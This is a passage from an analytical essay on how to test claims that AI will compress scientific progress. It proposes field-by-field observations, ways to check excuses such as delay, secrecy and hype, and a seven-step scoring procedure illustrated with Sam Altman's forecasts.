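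Twenty independent demonstrations with the same likelihood ratio would raise her probability from 30% to 49%. In practice, the demonstrations aren't independent because they come from a handful of capable models, so once she has seen a few, she should expect the rest.

Where a field has a good count, some of the probabilities can be calculated. On Green's list of open problems, the chance of 11 or more solutions in two years is about one in 600 at the old pace, 13% at twice that pace and 98% at five times that pace. These figures alone would raise her probability of compression from 30% to 88%. That is too high, because they leave out other reasons for a high count, such as a company spending millions of dollars on the list for publicity. If causes like that made a tripled rate 30% likely without compression, seeing one would raise her probability from 30% to only 46%.

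### What to look for in each field

The best observations are therefore those that other causes are unlikely to produce. The table lists one proposed observation for each of six fields, with thresholds of about three times the baseline.

| Field | Separating observation | Threshold | Likely confounder | Silence counts from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | Solutions to problems on Green's December 2025 list | 11 in 2027 and 2028 | Companies target famous lists | End of 2027 |
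| Software security | Flaws that attackers exploit in programs AI has searched, compared with similar programs it has not | A third as many | Defenders search some kinds of program first | End of 2028 |
| AI research | Yearly fall in the compute needed to reach a fixed level of performance | Three times as fast for two years | A one-time gain from a new training method | End of 2028 |
| Drugs | Number of drugs that pass Phase II each year | Three times the 2025 number | More money, or more familiar targets | End of 2031 |
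| Materials | Energy stored per kilogram in battery cells on sale | Improves three times as fast for three years | Better cell design with old materials | End of 2032 |
| Whole economy | Output per hour of work | 4.5% growth a year for five years | Investment in data centres | 2035 |

Mathematics has the earliest date because nobody has to wait for an experiment. At five times the old pace, the chance of three or fewer solutions in a year is about 2%, so the 2027 count alone would be informative.

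In security, the number of flaws found is an intermediate measure. Progress has been delivered when attackers have fewer flaws they can use. The total number of exploited flaws is a poor guide to this because attackers have AI too. METR reports that the US government's list of exploited flaws was on course to pass its 2025 total by early August. It helps to compare programs that have been searched for flaws with programs that haven't, since better attackers threaten both.

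METR's estimate of a doubling at Anthropic makes the near-baseline hypothesis hard to defend for AI research there, but it fits a modest rise better than fivefold compression. Cotra notes that a doubling is also the threshold in Anthropic's safety policy. That is a sensible level for a warning about risk but too low to establish compression. Chan and colleagues note that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, expects an automated AI researcher by 2028. If the pace is still only double by the end of that year, that would count against the optimists' forecasts.

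The last three dates are late because they allow time for trials, factories and the spread of new technology. A tripling in Phase II would still come years before the medicines themselves.

Some people offer much earlier dates. In August the mathematician Bartosz Naskręcki predicted that by the end of 2026 "say 99% of the current questions" in mathematics would have answers, a forecast METR calls extreme. More than half of Smale's 18 problems were still open in early December, so he is almost certain to be wrong. But he named a proportion and a date and committed to a fixed standard, which makes his forecast more useful than a vaguer one that nobody could prove wrong.

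### Excuses for missing evidence

When the expected evidence fails to appear, optimists can blame delay, secrecy or bad measurement. Any of these may be the right explanation. But if an optimist says that not seeing a tripled rate in 2030 is just as likely with compression as without it, then seeing one must also be equally likely either way, so he can't cite it as support for compression.

Delay is the easiest excuse to test, because if a slow step is holding up the results, the steps before it should already be moving faster. Ya Libnan's *AI is shrinking drug discovery timelines Big Pharma says* (2026) reports that in November, scientists at some of the largest drug companies said AI had cut the time it takes to produce new molecules and get them into the clinic by as much as half. If so, trial registries should show clearly more drugs entering Phase I by about 2028. If they don't, something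 other than slow trials is holding the companies back. According to Newsroom America, Isomorphic Labs, Google's AI drug spin-out, had not begun any human trials by December 2026, so slow trials can't yet explain its lack of medicines.

AI companies could plausibly be keeping gains secret, since they hide methods from competitors. They do announce some internal gains, and METR quotes two examples. Google DeepMind said its AlphaEvolve system had sped up one calculation used in training its Gemini models by 23%, which shortened training by 1%. OpenAI said work by GPT-5.6 Sol had improved the efficiency of its text generation by more than 15%. Auditors could test for larger hidden gains if they had access to the company's records. A company could also deposit dated descriptions of its discoveries with an auditor and open them two years later, so that outsiders could compare them with what others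 had found by then.

A discovery that nobody outside a company can use isn't delivered progress yet, so secrecy can at most mean that progress exists inside the company. Secrecy is a much weaker explanation for a lack of visible progress in medicines, because companies register their trials and can't sell a drug without telling a regulator what it is.

Altman has already offered a version of the measurement excuse. In *Sam Altman says the 'AI Singularity' Is near*, Sanders (2026) quotes him as saying that AI is "massively deflationary" and that GDP may go down while people's quality of life goes up a lot. Falling prices can reduce GDP in dollars, but economists' growth figures are adjusted for prices, so cheaper goods alone would not lower them. For those figures to fall while quality of life rose a lot, statisticians would have to miss most of the price falls, or the gains would have to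 be in things people don't buy.

Measures that don't use prices can test whether GDP is missing faster progress. If life is improving several times as fast as before, death rates should fall faster, people should spend fewer days ill, and households should have more of the goods that became cheap. If GDP and all of these measures stay on their old trends, bad measurement is no longer a good explanation for why GDP growth hasn't sped up.

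### Excuses for unwelcome evidence

Sceptics can also explain away a rise in the count of discoveries by saying that the problems were easy, that someone spent a lot of money, or that the announcements are hype. Each is a reason to expect a high count without compression, so a sceptic who thought one of them was likely should have said so before the count rose.

A list of problems ranked in advance by importance or difficulty can test whether AI is solving only the easy ones. Thomas Bloom posted his choice of the ten most important Erdős problems in April 2026. METR notes that one of them, the unit distance conjecture, was solved shortly afterwards. One solution is little evidence about the rate of progress, and some of Bloom's entries are too loosely defined to count. If solutions keep coming from the top of a ranked list after the problems at the bottom have run out, AI is not solving only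 the easy ones.

Extra spending is harder to rule out. Linford (2026) reports in *A Swarm of 10,000 AI Agents Solved Navier-Stokes* that OpenAI used roughly 10,000 agents on the Navier–Stokes problem, which is more help than almost any mathematician has had. In drug discovery, Isomorphic has raised $5 billion and Boltz $110 million, according to Dogum's *Top 12 AI Drug Discovery Signals Of 2026*. If companies triple their spending and get three times as many drug candidates, AI may not have made research any more productive.

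The right measure for this is progress per dollar of research spending, which Jones's model uses. A direct test would give AI the same budget each year to solve a new sample of problems of similar difficulty. The number solved each year would show whether progress per dollar was increasing.

Money alone has not been enough to speed up progress so far. The AI researcher Jerry Tworek observed that people had spent heavily on using AI to improve the nanoGPT training record, with "not much coming out of it yet". Smith recalls in *A golden age of science is coming* (2026) that before AI, adding ever more researchers did not stop progress from slowing. If AI lets companies buy discoveries that no amount of money could have bought in 2020, the faster progress is still real, and spending explains only part of it.

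The charge of hype concerns whether the announced results are real, so outside checks can settle it. Someone could list every AI discovery announced in one quarter and count how many had been verified by a proof checker, replicated or accepted by an official record-keeper a year later. By August, the organisers of the CIFAR-10 speed record had accepted one AI-set time but not a later claim of 1.828 seconds, and METR mentions doubts about whether that later entry kept to the intent of the rules. Only the accepted time should count. The Navier–Stokes proof has passed Lean, so that result is not hype, regardless of any publicity OpenAI gained from it.

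### A procedure for the next claim

In a podcast interview released on 6 December 2026, Altman said that AI-assisted research could make one year of work rival 100 to 1,000 years of progress, according to EconoTimes' *Sam Altman Says AI Could Compress Scientific Progress* (2026). The seven steps here use his claim as the example, but they would suit any claim that progress will be compressed into less time.

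1. Find the original words, and decide whether they describe progress or predict it. Sanders quotes Altman as saying it is hard to have a strong intuition about how quickly models smarter than people could work: "is that a thousand years or a hundred years or something else". So the range expresses uncertainty about future models. Altman did not say that any of this progress had arrived.

2. Fill in what is missing. "Science" is too broad, so take mathematics and the lower factor of 100. Mathematicians used to solve about 2% of the open problems on Green's list each year, and a century at that rate would settle 87% of them. A panel could draw 100 open problems of similar difficulty at random every January. The claim passes if people or AI systems solve at least 87 of them within the year, in any year up to 2031. Altman gave no deadline, so 2031 is the tester's choice.

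3. Place the evidence on the chain from capability to technology. Sanders offers rentosertib as a sign that some of what Altman predicted is already happening. It is a candidate drug in a Phase III trial, designed with the AI of several years ago. A field near its baseline could have produced it too.

4. Work out what the bottlenecks allow. By the basic formula, a factor of 100 requires AI to take over at least 99% of the time that research takes, and a factor of 1,000 requires 99.9%. Altman accepts that a drug candidate found in weeks would still need trials, manufacturing and approval, so his range can't apply to medicines unless those steps change. Nor can it apply to everything else. A century of the usual price falls in one year would cut solar modules to a few millionths of their present price, far less than the cost of the glass.

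5. Choose an early observation and write down the probabilities before looking. Ten years' progress would settle 18 of the panel's 100 problems. Suppose someone gives the claim a 20% chance, and thinks that at least 18 solutions in 2028 has a probability of 0.8 if the claim will come true and 0.2 if it won't. Seeing them would raise 20% to 50%, and not seeing them would lower it to about 6%.

6. Agree on the acceptable excuses, with a test for each. EconoTimes reports that Altman named computing power as the bottleneck and expects planned data centres to ease it. The tester should therefore record how much computing capacity OpenAI plans to have by 2031. If it gets that capacity and the mathematics doesn't speed up, a shortage of computing power is no excuse.

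7. Score the result on the date, without moving it. For each forecaster, take the probability given at the start, subtract 1 if the claim passed or 0 if it failed, and square the result. Lower is better. If the claim fails, someone who gave it 20% scores 0.04 and someone who gave it 90% scores 0.81. One score may be luck, so forecasters should keep a record over many claims.

A pass would establish the claim only for mathematics. For biology, Altman's prediction that the common cold "will just be over" provides a convenient test. Colds are frequent and last only days, so a trial of a preventive drug or vaccine could give a clear answer within one winter. Slow disease progression couldn't explain a delay, although a regulator would still want to know whether the product was safe to give to millions of healthy people.
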